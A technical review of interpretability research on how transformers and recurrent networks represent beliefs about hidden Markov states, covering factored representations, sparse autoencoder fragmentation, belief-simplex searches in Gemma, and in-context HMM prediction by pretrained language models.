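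Part of the structure is already present in the token embeddings, before any attention. The trained embedding matrix uses only about 12 dimensions for its 432 tokens. Storing each token's five hidden parts separately requires 12 dimensions, two for each part with three possible values and three for each part with four. Training had therefore split each token into its hidden parts, though the embeddings can't contain beliefs about the context because each depends on only one token.

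This fits the account of attention in the one-layer Mess3 networks, where the belief after attention is a sum of corrections, one per token. If every embedding is a sum of five parts in separate subspaces, so is any weighted sum of embeddings. The factors therefore stay in separate subspaces unless a later nonlinear step combines them.

Shai and colleagues then made the processes depend on one another. Each process after the first switched between settings according to the sub-token the previous process had just emitted. The matrices were still tensor products, so the theory again predicted ten dimensions, and the trained network used about ten.

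### When factoring costs accuracy

Shai and colleagues' factored world hypothesis is the stronger claim that transformers are biased towards separate, orthogonal subspaces even when a larger representation would predict better. To test it, they replaced each token with a random one with probability ε, and trained networks at eight noise levels, from ε = 0 to 0.5.

Noise correlates the beliefs because the observer doesn't know which tokens are genuine. Suppose the beliefs about two variables are both (0.5, 0.5), and a genuine token would change both to (0.9, 0.1). If the token is equally likely to be genuine or noise, the observer has to average the two outcomes:

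| Joint belief | Both in state 1 | Only the first in state 1 | Only the second in state 1 | Neither in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the token is genuine | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| If the token is noise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Product of the separate beliefs | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The average is not a product, because later evidence that the first variable is in state 1 would make it more likely that the token was genuine, which would raise the probability that the second variable is in state 1 from 0.70 to about 0.76.

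At every noise level, the activations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When ε was 0.05 or lower, they stayed near ten. At higher noise levels, they slowly spread into more dimensions as the loss kept falling. Even at ε = 0.5, though, the final distribution of variance looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

Shai and colleagues conclude that networks tend toward the factored form during training, even when it is less accurate. The experiment shows that the networks learned the factored form first and the correlations later, but this order has a simpler explanation. Separate beliefs capture most of the information about each process, and correlations between them add a refinement. A network that learns whatever reduces the loss fastest would therefore pass through the factored form without any special tendency to factor.

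The 95% threshold could also hide some of the correlations, if the network stores them in directions with very little variance.

### Recurrent networks

The same researchers repeated the experiment with independent factors on plain recurrent networks and LSTMs. Linear probes found all five factors in every network, but the dimension counts were less clear-cut. A 32-unit plain recurrent network needed about 10 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance, and a 64-unit one needed about 16. The variance in a 32-unit LSTM was also spread over more dimensions than in the transformers.

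These networks were all too small to hold the joint representation. A plain recurrent network with 256 units was large enough, but its activations were still much closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one. Factoring is therefore not unique to transformers, but it is less sharp in recurrent networks, and Shai and colleagues leave open why.

### How hard a test this was

Shai and colleagues point out that each factor's state corresponds one to one to the distribution of its next sub-token. Mess3 and the Bloch Walk each have this property on their own, and it limits what the combined experiment can show.

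When the factors are independent, a token's probability is the product of five sub-token probabilities. The softmax takes the logarithm of this probability as the token's score, so each score is a sum of five terms, one per factor. Each Mess3 factor contributes two independent numbers to these scores and each Bloch Walk contributes three, so 12 numbers determine all 432 scores. Any network that predicts these sequences accurately must therefore have something close to this factored form after its last layer, which is where the researchers counted dimensions. The score calculation doesn't require the subspaces to be orthogonal or the rest of the residual stream to be nearly empty, so those findings are still informative. But a factor like Random-Random-XOR, whose next bit reveals little about its state, would be a much better test of whether networks keep separate beliefs for later use.

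The later growth in dimensions in the noise experiment could come from calculating the output rather than from correlated beliefs. With noise, the probability of a token is a weighted average of the noise-free prediction and a constant, and the logarithm of that average isn't a sum of separate terms. Even a network with perfectly separate beliefs would therefore need extra dimensions to calculate its scores.

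The tokens were also unusually informative. Every combination of sub-tokens had its own token, so without noise the five processes were never competing explanations for the same evidence. In the example of the curt message, either mood or format could explain the curtness.

*Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (Schwarcz, 2026) studied hidden variables that interact. Each variable keeps the same value throughout an episode, and the probability of every observed bit depends on the combination of values. The task is to infer the value of one variable. Schwarcz compared an exact observer, which tracks all combinations, with a naive one, which tracks each variable separately and averages over the others at every step. The naive observer was less accurate, and the gap grew as observations accumulated and as more variables interacted. With two variables, the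 naive observer sometimes became confident of a wrong answer.

Fully trained LSTMs matched the exact observer. Echo state networks, which train only their output weights and leave their recurrent connections random, did only as well as the naive observer. The networks received a description of the interactions as input and were trained to output the exact belief. Recurrent networks can therefore learn to account for correlations when the training signal contains them, but this result doesn't show that next-token prediction would teach them to.

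The case for factoring in large language models is so far theoretical. Shai and colleagues argue that models trained on massive datasets must be under extreme pressure to factor, because a joint representation would need exponentially more dimensions than they have. This is a good reason to expect some form of compression, but a network could also compress by ignoring variables that rarely matter, or by keeping only a few important correlations. Jerpelea proposes planting several hidden variables at once in natural-looking text, which would allow a more realistic test.

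### Finding the parts of a generator

In these experiments, the researchers built the generator from known factors. In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) ask how to find the parts of a generator that is given as a single block. They work with transducers, machines that turn an input sequence into an output sequence using a hidden memory. An HMM is a transducer without an input. When one transducer's output is another's input, the matrices of the combined machine are tensor products, as in the definition of conditional independence.

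To reverse this process, an algorithm searches for a group of variables that the remaining ones could drive. When the hidden memories are known, a group passes if its present memory and future inputs contain everything in the past that matters for its future. When only the observed sequences are available, a group passes if its past outputs carry no information about future inputs beyond what past inputs already provide. If they do carry such information, the outputs can't simply be a response to the inputs. The algorithm repeatedly removes the smallest group that passes, until nothing more can be split off.

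The running example is a Mars rover. The camera image depends on the motor commands only through the rover's position, so navigation forms a separate module. The weather is another module, since the rover can't affect it. Battery charge and internal temperature have to share a module, because the heater drains the battery and the battery's efficiency depends on the temperature.

Boyd and colleagues also prove that if each module is a minimal predictor of its own outputs given its inputs, the combined machine is a minimal predictor of the whole. The combined machine's causal state is then a list of the modules' causal states. For such generators, a list of separate states is as complete as a joint state, which is a stronger reason for factoring than compactness.

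No one has tried the method on a trained network. It excludes feedback between modules, it can produce different decompositions depending on the choices made while applying it, and its tests need probabilities over long histories, which are often impractical to calculate. It also starts from variables that are already separate, such as a camera image and a voltage reading. A language model receives a single stream of tokens and would first have to find the separate variables in it, as the transformers did when they split 432 tokens into sub-tokens.

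### The case for fractured representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that gradient descent towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured, entangled representations, which are nearly the opposite of factored ones. A representation is fractured if the network has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another.

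Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from small networks that calculate the color of each pixel from its position. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred one such network over many generations, by picking images they liked, until it drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same picture. Left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers of the bred network but only at the output of the trained one. Changing a single weight in the bred network could alter the mouth alone, whereas changing one in the trained network distorted the whole image.

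Kumar and colleagues also look for signs of fracture in language models. GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. They take this as clear evidence that the model used different procedures for different objects. However, a single addition procedure would also fail if the model had misread one of the numbers. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, and they note that its correct answers could come from one unified procedure or from several separate ones that cover more cases.

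The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to. The dimension counts show that the beliefs about five variables occupy mostly separate directions, which is evidence against entanglement. But they don't test for fracture, because a network could keep a belief in one plane and still update it by different mechanisms in different contexts.

The training data also differed. Each batch for the main transformer held 25,000 sequences of eight tokens, so each of the 432 combinations appeared several hundred times per update, and treating the factors separately was the simplest way to predict all of them. The skull network had to fit only one image, which it could do without using the image's symmetry. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to do the most harm where data are sparse, and in natural text most combinations of topic, format, mood and other conditions are rare. Training a network on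 known factors while withholding many of their combinations would show whether its beliefs about the factors remain separate on combinations absent from training.

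## Belief states, features and sparse autoencoders

Fitting a linear probe requires a known target, and nobody can calculate the exact belief states for ordinary text. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no such target, so they are an obvious tool for finding belief states in pretrained language models, but their design assumes a structure that belief states do not have.

### The objective and its assumptions

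An SAE approximates an activation vector x by

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is the direction of one latent and has length 1, each strength z is zero or positive, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts the directions, and the encoder that calculates the strengths from x, to minimize the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

A larger λ increases the penalty on latent activity, so fewer latents are active at a time. Many newer SAEs limit the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero.

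The SAE objective makes sense if a model has many features, each with its own direction, and each activation is a sum of the few that are present in that context. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) say SAEs rest on the expectation that training for both accuracy and sparsity will align the learned directions with the model's true features. In practice, researchers also treat latents as independent units and describe each one by the texts that activate it most strongly.

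A belief about a hidden state doesn't fit the assumption that features are sparse and independent. Mess3 has three hidden states, and none of their probabilities ever reaches zero. If an SAE had one latent per state, with a strength equal to the state's probability, all three latents would be active at every token. They would also be dependent, because the probabilities sum to 1, so one can rise only if another falls.

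The directions from the center of the belief triangle to its three corners are also related. They sum to zero, and in an undistorted triangle they are 120° apart, so a step towards A is also a step away from B and C. These angles reflect the fact that raising the probability of one state lowers the total probability of the others, whereas the angle between two unrelated features matters only because overlapping features interfere with each other.

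### Two ways to cover a triangle

An SAE can still reconstruct a belief triangle. In one solution, the constant c is the center of the triangle, and three latents point from it to the corners. Because these three directions sum to zero, subtracting the smallest probability from all three probabilities leaves the position unchanged, so only two latents have to be active. For the belief (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the latents have strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0, in units of the distance from the center to a corner. The reconstruction is exact, and anyone who knows that the three latents belong together can recover the belief from their strengths.

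The other solution has many latents, only one of which is active at a time. If n directions are evenly spaced around the center, every point lies within an angle of π/n of the nearest one. For a point at distance r from the center, the best reconstruction with a single latent therefore misses by at most r·sin(π/n). With three latents, this error can be serious. A single corner latent can get no closer to the belief (½, ½, 0) than (½, ¼, ¼), which gives the impossible state C the same probability as B.

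| Evenly spaced latents | Largest error with one active latent | Largest total strength for an exact reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87r | 2.00r |
| 6 | 0.50r | 1.15r |
| 12 | 0.26r | 1.04r |
| 24 | 0.13r | 1.01r |

The last column shows why the penalty on total strength favors extra latents even when three are enough. To reach a point midway between two corner directions, the two corner latents need a strength of r each, or 2r in total, while a single latent that points at it needs only r.

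*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a more general version. It considers a feature whose values are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, and an SAE that already has d perpendicular directions to describe it. The penalty makes the SAE slightly understate each coordinate. Adding one latent along a diagonal can correct several of these errors at once, which lowers the loss. The proof allows negative strengths and does not cover TopK SAEs.

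They also show how the number of directions grows when at most k latents may be active and k is less than d. If t is the size of the feature and ε the largest permitted error, the number grows at least in proportion to

(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

For a triangle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error takes about twice as many latents, as in the table. A belief over eleven states has ten dimensions, so with one active latent the exponent is 9, and halving the error multiplies the bound by 512. The theorem assumes that the feature takes every value within some region. Beliefs that form a fractal leave gaps, so they may need fewer latents than the bound gives.

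Twelve such latents would look like twelve separate features to someone inspecting the SAE. In a Mess3 network, one latent might respond to long runs of A, the next to runs of A with an occasional B, and so on. Each would have a plausible description, but no single description would show that all twelve latents are parts of one two-dimensional variable. Rotating the twelve directions slightly would give nearly the same reconstruction, so an SAE trained from a different random initialization could produce a different list of features. A wider dictionary could produce a longer list, so the number of features would depend on the SAE as well as the model.

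### Curved features in Llama

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of fragmentation in Llama-3.1-8B. They chose concepts whose values vary continuously or form a cycle, such as temperatures, ages, colors, years and days of the week. The model's activations for each concept lie along a curve or a surface. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from one value's average to another's, the output probabilities changed smoothly, so the model uses positions along the curve or surface.

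They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent such a shape. In capture, a small, fixed group of latents is active everywhere on the shape, and their directions span it. In shattering, each latent covers its own region. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active, but no small group of them is enough to represent the shape. The three corner latents of the triangle come close to capture, and the twelve-latent solution is an example of shattering.

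All five types of SAE that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama showed dilution. As they added latents to the reconstruction of a concept, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the concept's number of dimensions. Individual latents responded to limited ranges of values. When the concept was the calendar year, some latents were active once every ten years and others indicated the decade. This pattern might partly reflect how the model represents numbers, so not every set of partial latents is necessarily an artifact of the SAE. These concepts also differ from beliefs because their values appear in the text, which leaves the model little to infer.

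### Dense latents

A belief can also produce dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens. If a hidden variable has two states, the possible beliefs form a line segment. Because a latent's strength cannot be negative, an SAE needs two latents with opposite directions, one for each side of the segment's center. If the variable is relevant throughout the text, one of the two is nearly always active. Sparsity penalties discourage dense latents, and some researchers have suspected that those that still appear are artifacts of training.

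Sun and Stolfo (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense latents tend to form opposite pairs. When they removed the subspace of these latents from the activations and trained new SAEs, fewer dense latents formed, which suggests that the density comes from the model. They linked some dense latents to position in the text, some to parts of speech and others to how uncertain the model's prediction is. A belief about two states would produce opposite pairs, but so would any quantity that varies in both directions around an average.

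### Searching for belief simplexes in Gemma

If an SAE spreads a belief over several latents, it may be possible to find the group and put the belief back together. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with a published SAE for layer 20. The SAE has 16,384 latents, about 68 of which are active on a typical token. The search had five steps:

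1. Sort the latents' directions into 512 groups, and separately into 768, so that the directions in each group lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace.
2. For each group, add up what its latents contribute to the activation at each token of ordinary web text and ignore all other latents. Each token then gives one point.
3. Fit simplexes with two to seven corners to these points. The fitting method, AANet, is a neural network that describes every point as a mixture of a few extreme points.
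4. Keep the groups whose fitting error stops falling sharply at three or more corners. (With two corners, a simplex is just a line.)
5. Test whether the mixture coordinates predict the model's output better than the best single latent in the group.

The clustering in the first step can recognize a shared subspace only if it contains more latents than dimensions, because any three directions lie in a three-dimensional subspace. The method is therefore better suited to finding a belief that the SAE has split across many latents than one it has captured with a few. Bhalla and colleagues also found that similar directions are a poor guide to which latents belong together. They compared five measures on nine latents, three each for colors, days and temperatures. Directional similarity did not separate the three groups, but measures of which latents are active together did.

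### A test on known beliefs

Levinson first ran the search on a small transformer trained on three versions of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk at once, the same design that Shai and colleagues used to test for separate beliefs. One group of latents matched each process, and a sixth contained noise. A linear regression from each group to the exact belief had the following R² on held-out data:

| Process | R² |
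|---|---|
| Mess3, first version | 0.893 |
| Mess3, second version | 0.719 |
| Mess3, third version | 0.314 |
| Bloch Walk, first version | 0.551 |
| Bloch Walk, second version | 0.577 |
| Mean | 0.611 |

In the best group, one latent was active mainly near one corner of the triangle and another near the other two. The SAE had split the belief between latents, and the clustering put those latents in one group. The simplex fit correctly found three corners for the Mess3 groups. But a simplex fit always returns corners, and the Bloch Walk's disc has none, so the method can find where a state is stored and still describe it wrongly.

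The figures come from the best combination of settings that Levinson tried. Researchers would have no comparable way to choose the settings for a language model, because nobody knows the true beliefs in that case.

### What the search found in Gemma

Thirteen groups from Gemma passed the geometric screening, eleven with three corners and two with four. For comparison, Levinson divided the latents into random groups of the same sizes, and three of these also passed.

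The main test used the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities varied most. For each, Levinson fitted one linear prediction from the mixture coordinates and another from each latent in the group, then compared the coordinates' R² with that of the best latent. The test was run separately on points near the corners and on points in the interior of the simplex. The table shows how often the coordinates won, along with scores from a steering test:

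| Cluster | Latents | Coordinates win, near corners | Coordinates win, interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | not tested |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | not tested |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| Other eight candidates | 4 to 26 | 0% to 20% | 0% to 16% | 0.118 to 0.356 (one not tested) |
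| Three null clusters | 17 to 51 | 0% to 22% | 0% | 0.150 to 0.358 |

The five named clusters each passed at least one of the two tests. The caption of the original table mentions a null cluster that passes on interior points, but according to the table's entries and the main text, no null cluster does.

Levinson argues that passing the test rules out a "tiling artifact", in which latents cover different regions without encoding a mixture, but the test is too weak to show this. The coordinates of a triangle contain two independent numbers, and a single latent contains only one. Suppose a model only sorts text into three types and the SAE has one latent for each. No single latent can distinguish all three types, so the coordinates could outperform every latent near the corners even though the model represents no uncertainty. Interior points are better evidence, since a purely categorical variable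 should produce few of them. Comparing the coordinates with the best pair of latents would be fairer than comparing them with the best single one.

The null clusters had the same advantage and still failed, so the extra number alone does not explain the result. But two of the three null clusters were nearly twice as large as the largest candidate, which makes them an imperfect comparison. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, are also too small, because they were calculated as if 50 predictions on the same texts were independent.

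### Steering towards a corner

Levinson also tested whether moving the activations towards a corner changes the text Gemma writes. One language model described each corner from examples, and a second judged whether Gemma's continuation matched the description of the target corner. Five candidates did not qualify because the judge could not recognize enough of their corners even in ordinary text. Four of them had passed the prediction test, so only one cluster has positive results on both tests.

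That cluster, 768_596, seems to distinguish third-person, first-person and second-person writing. It had the highest steering score, 0.419, but the best null cluster reached 0.358. If the scores of real and null clusters came from the same distribution, one of the eight real clusters would have the top score 73% of the time, because there are more real clusters than null ones. Most of the points near any corner were near the second-person one, but the judge could hardly recognize it. In the interior, where a mixed belief would show up, the coordinates predicted nothing (mean R² −0.003), while the best single latent reached 0.093.

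The coordinates of cluster 512_181, by contrast, outperformed the best latent for all 50 tokens in both tests. Their mean R² near the corners was 0.612, compared with 0.539 for the best latent. However, the cluster's corners have no consistent interpretation. Levinson suggests that the cluster may encode a real variable that is hard to put into words, or may combine several unrelated distinctions. The study shows that some groups of latents carry more predictive information than any one of their members. It is still unknown whether Gemma uses any of these groups to represent a probability distribution over hidden states.

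A model could still represent a belief even if steering had weak or uneven effects. In Mess3, raising the belief in state A from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the log-probability of token A by 0.31, but raising the belief from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by only 0.10. The same steering step can therefore have different effects in different contexts, even if its direction is exactly right.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found that the effect of an SAE latent on Gemma-2-2B's output normally varies with context. They removed one latent at a time from the SAE's reconstruction in many contexts and recorded how the output tokens' scores changed. For most latents, the changes did not share a single direction. Latents involved in recalling a city's country often had effects confined to a few dimensions, while the effects of latents involved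 in copying or following rules in the prompt were mostly scattered.

### SAEs on problems with known answers

Othello should suit SAEs better than Mess3 does, because the moves fully determine the state of every square. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) introduced a benchmark that compares SAE latents with the true state of a game board. In an early report by Huben and colleagues, SAEs found only 9 of 180 board features in Othello-GPT.

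In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) applied the benchmark to eight types of SAE with similar sparsity. The benchmark's coverage score measures how well the best single latent identifies each fact about the board, such as "this square holds one of my discs". Its reconstruction score measures how well the whole board can be rebuilt from all the active latents that indicate a fact with at least 95% precision. Both are F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of true facts found.

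Coverage reached only about 0.5, but its maximum was 0.667 because the scoring leaves out empty squares. Reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, depending on the SAE. A linear probe of the same layer classified 99.4% of squares correctly. The probe's accuracy is not directly comparable with the SAE scores, but the spread between SAEs shows that a good one can recover most of the board, while another can miss much of it even though the activations clearly contain it.

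Cao and colleagues also found a case in which an SAE helps. To detect illegal moves without labeled examples, they scored each move by how much the activations changed from one turn to the next. Using the raw activations, an illegal move scored higher than a legal one 68% of the time. Using the latents of the best SAE, this rose to about 75%. A supervised linear probe reached 94%, but it had to learn from examples of illegal moves.

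*Markovian Circuit Tracing* contains the only direct comparison on HMMs. Abdullah X repeated the test of transitions between clusters on SAE latents. The divergence from the true transition probabilities was higher (worse) with the SAE than without it in all three versions: 0.117 versus 0.114 in the easy version, 0.258 versus 0.221 in the medium version, and 0.416 versus 0.360 in the hard version.

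The SAE made no real difference in the easy version and made the results worse in the other two. This is weak evidence about what a well-trained SAE could do, because this one had only 128 latents and was trained with a single fixed setting for two passes through activations from 480 short sequences. It also allowed up to 16 active latents, while a belief over four states has only three dimensions.

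### When good scores do not show that an SAE has found features

SAEs can fail even when their assumptions hold exactly. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors in 100 dimensions, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave the SAEs the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but three other types of SAE recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance.

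In a second version, some directions were far more common than others, as features are in real text. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. So a rare hidden state might have no latent of its own, even in an SAE with good overall reconstruction.

On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with ones whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. On common benchmarks, the restricted SAEs did almost as well:

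| Benchmark | Normal SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The requirement that directions stay close to their starting points was loose. The cosine between a direction and its starting point had to stay above 0.8, so a latent that starts at right angles to a feature can still turn until its cosine with that feature is 0.6. When the directions could not move at all, explained variance fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts was 0.57 to 0.62. Training therefore contributes something, but high scores on these benchmarks do not prove that an SAE has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict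 on SAEs.

Levinson's null clusters do not address this problem, because they regroup the latents of a normally trained SAE. Running the same search on an SAE with fixed random directions, or on an untrained network, would show how many simplexes appear without any learned features.

### The case for groups of latents

An SAE can retain information that its single latents fail to capture. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE with accurate reconstructions must preserve the geometry of the activations, even if it divides that geometry among many latents. They also argue that this fragmentation explains some well-known complaints about SAEs. For example, steering with one latent may work badly because it moves the activations off a curved surface instead of along it.

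An SAE can also suggest variables that researchers had not thought to probe for. Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of latents in one of their Llama SAEs by fitting an Ising model, a model from physics in which every pair of units has a coupling. After allowing for all the other latents, a positive coupling means that two latents tend to be active together, and a negative one means that they tend to exclude each other. Both kinds help identify groups, because latents that capture a shape are active together, while those that shatter it are active at different times. The method recovered the groups for temperatures and colors without labels, and found an unexpected one related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They still call grouping after training a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the couplings less clear.

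Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, measured how much grouping helps. They generated vectors from 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices, with four present at a time. The table shows the mean R² for recovering a feature:

| Method | Features occur independently | Features tend to occur together |
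|---|---|---|
| Best single SAE latent | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE latents grouped after training (two methods) | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.41 and 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping latents recovered much of what single latents missed, but it worked less well when different features tended to occur together, as hidden variables in text often do. For instance, formal writing is more common in some topics than in others.

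### Methods built for features with several dimensions

A block-sparse featurizer, the method in the last row, builds the groups into training. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced it for features that lie on curved shapes. The featurizer's dictionary consists of small blocks of directions, and it approximates an activation by summing contributions from a few blocks. Sparsity applies only to the choice of blocks, so every coordinate within an active block can take any value, positive or negative. A block therefore needs as many directions as there are dimensions in the space that a shape occupies. A circle needs two, even though a single angle specifies a position on it. Two directions would also be enough for a belief triangle.

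Dalili and Mahdavi's method is similar but adds a penalty that encourages each group to use no more dimensions than it needs. They compared it with an ordinary SAE on Mistral-7B's activations for month names, which form a ring. They selected 77 SAE latents that responded to month names, and the 12 most important accounted for 28% of the activity in that set. With their method they selected 8 groups, and the top two accounted for 67%. One of these groups contained the complete ring in calendar order. In their comparisons on GPT-2, however, their method reconstructed activations less accurately.

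A feature can still end up divided between two blocks, as some features sometimes did when Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten featurizers that differed only in their random starting point. The flat disk, probably the shape in their test most like a belief triangle, was among the shapes whose recovery varied from run to run. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. In the opposite error, up to three unrelated linear features shared one block.

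Two further problems are specific to beliefs. First, a block may contain the whole triangle without showing where its corners are, because rotating the directions within a block doesn't change the reconstruction. Finding the hidden states would still require a simplex fit like Levinson's. Second, the featurizer that Jerpelea and Ananthram tested keeps only the blocks with the largest contributions. If zero corresponds to the center of the triangle, a completely uncertain belief contributes nothing, so the block switches off as it would if the variable were irrelevant. Researchers could test whether a featurizer can distinguish these cases by training a transformer on several Mess3 processes, each active in only some of the sequences.

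## Beliefs that pretrained models form from a prompt

Researchers can check a pretrained model's beliefs more easily than Levinson could in Gemma if they produce the prompt with a known generator. The model then has to infer from the prompt both which generator produced it and what state that generator is in.

### In-context learning as belief about the source

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt while its weights stay the same. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, explain it as a consequence of optimal prediction. Suppose that each training text comes from one of several sources. After a context w, Bayes' rule gives

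belief in source c ∝ (share of texts that come from c) × (probability that c produces w)

The best prediction is the average of the sources' predictions, weighted by the belief in each source. If each source is an HMM, an ideal observer holds a belief about every combination of source and hidden state.

The main argument holds whatever mechanism the network uses. In a stationary process, a longer context can't increase the average uncertainty about the next token, so a network that reaches the lowest possible loss must predict at least as well late in a text as early in it. Riechers and colleagues calculated the lowest possible loss at each position for several small processes, and the losses of the transformers they trained approached these values.

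In one of their examples, a network has learned from three coins, which land heads with probability ¼, ½ and ¾, and now reads tosses of the fair one. Before the first toss, it correctly gives heads a probability of ½. After one head, it assigns the three coins probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 and predicts heads with probability 0.58, so the expected loss on the next toss rises from 1 bit to 1.02. With 29 coins whose biases are evenly spaced, the loss rises to 1.07 bits and takes longer to fall again. Simplex, the research group of Shai and Riechers, reports the same temporary rise in trained networks. A model's response to a prompt therefore depends on all the sources in its training data, including those that did not produce the prompt.

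In another experiment, each text came from one of two sources, which mixed filler words with either "Mr. Dursley" or "Mr. Wonka". The transformers learned to reuse the name from earlier in the text, and their loss fell abruptly, as it usually does when induction heads form. The hidden variable, which is the source, stays the same for the whole text and has no nested structure. This suggests that a persistent hidden variable is enough for models to learn this behavior, even without hierarchy. However, a GRU, which has no attention heads, showed the same abrupt fall, so the loss curve alone does not prove that induction heads formed.

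The theory covers prompts that resemble the training data. A long string of letters generated by an arbitrary HMM is unlike most web text, so the theory doesn't predict how well a language model will handle it.

### How well language models predict HMMs

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, found that language models predict strings generated by hidden Markov models (HMMs) with close to the theoretically optimal accuracy. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai and colleagues investigated how they do it. They tested 12 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. The HMMs had four hidden states and came in 75 settings, which combined five levels of randomness in the transitions between states, five in the tokens, and three vocabulary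 sizes (two, four or eight tokens). Prompts were up to 4,096 tokens long. The researchers ignored the probability that a model gave to tokens outside the HMM's vocabulary and rescaled the rest.

As the prompts grew longer, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer who knows the matrices. The Qwen models did so most consistently. The OLMo models got worse on prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more, and Llama-3.1-8B's performance dropped sharply at 4,096 tokens. In the easiest setting, the same token repeats forever, yet most models did not keep predicting it.

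### Three candidate algorithms

Dai and colleagues compared the models' predictions with those of several known algorithms. Three classes came close enough to remain candidates:

| Class | What it learns from the prompt | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear n-gram | A weight for each token at each of the last n positions | Adds up the weights of the last n tokens |
| Nonlinear n-gram | What followed each combination of n tokens | Looks up the latest combination |
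| Spectral | How often single tokens, pairs and triples occur | Builds a matrix for each token and uses it to update a belief |

With four tokens and a window of four, the linear version has 16 inputs and the nonlinear version has 4⁴ = 256. The spectral method is the closest to belief tracking. Its matrices serve the same purpose as T(x), but it estimates them from counts, and the entries of its belief vectors need not be probabilities.

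None of the three classes matched the language models in every setting and at every length. Dai and colleagues also proved that transformers can implement all three, so the architecture doesn't rule any of them out.

They excluded a fourth algorithm, Baum–Welch, which repeatedly adjusts an HMM's parameters to fit the prompt, because it predicts well from very short prompts, whereas the language models improve gradually. But they gave Baum–Welch the correct number of hidden states, which the models did not know. The comparison shows that the models learn more slowly than Baum–Welch, but the models might still estimate an HMM less efficiently.

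### A finite window in a small transformer

Dai and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on a single three-state HMM to see what the architecture tends to learn. The HMM never changed, so the network did not need in-context learning. It attended mostly to the last six tokens. A linear probe on the activations after attention could recover the token at each recent position. When the researchers fed the probe's output into the best additive predictor for an eight-token window, the resulting map from activations to token scores almost exactly matched the network's own.

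The final predictions were closer to a nonlinear n-gram. They matched a table of token combinations with a cosine similarity of about 1.0, while their similarity to the additive predictor fell to 0.97 for longer windows. Attention therefore seems to collect a separate contribution from each token, and the MLP seems to combine them, much as in the one-layer Mess3 networks. The activations after attention matched the table less well (0.76), but 64 dimensions are too few for a linear copy of the 3⁴ = 81 combinations of even four tokens.

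The attention window widened as the tokens became noisier, as expected. It also widened as the transitions became more random, which is puzzling. By the paper's own definitions, more random transitions make the influence of past states fade faster, so a shorter window should have been enough. The paper, however, describes this case as slower mixing.

### Replacing beliefs inside Qwen

Dai and colleagues then looked inside Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. Their method, the Principal Activations Probe, works on one layer at a time:

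1. Find the k directions along which the activations vary most, and ignore the rest.
2. Fit a ridge regression from these k coordinates to a target, such as the exact belief or an n-gram model's prediction.
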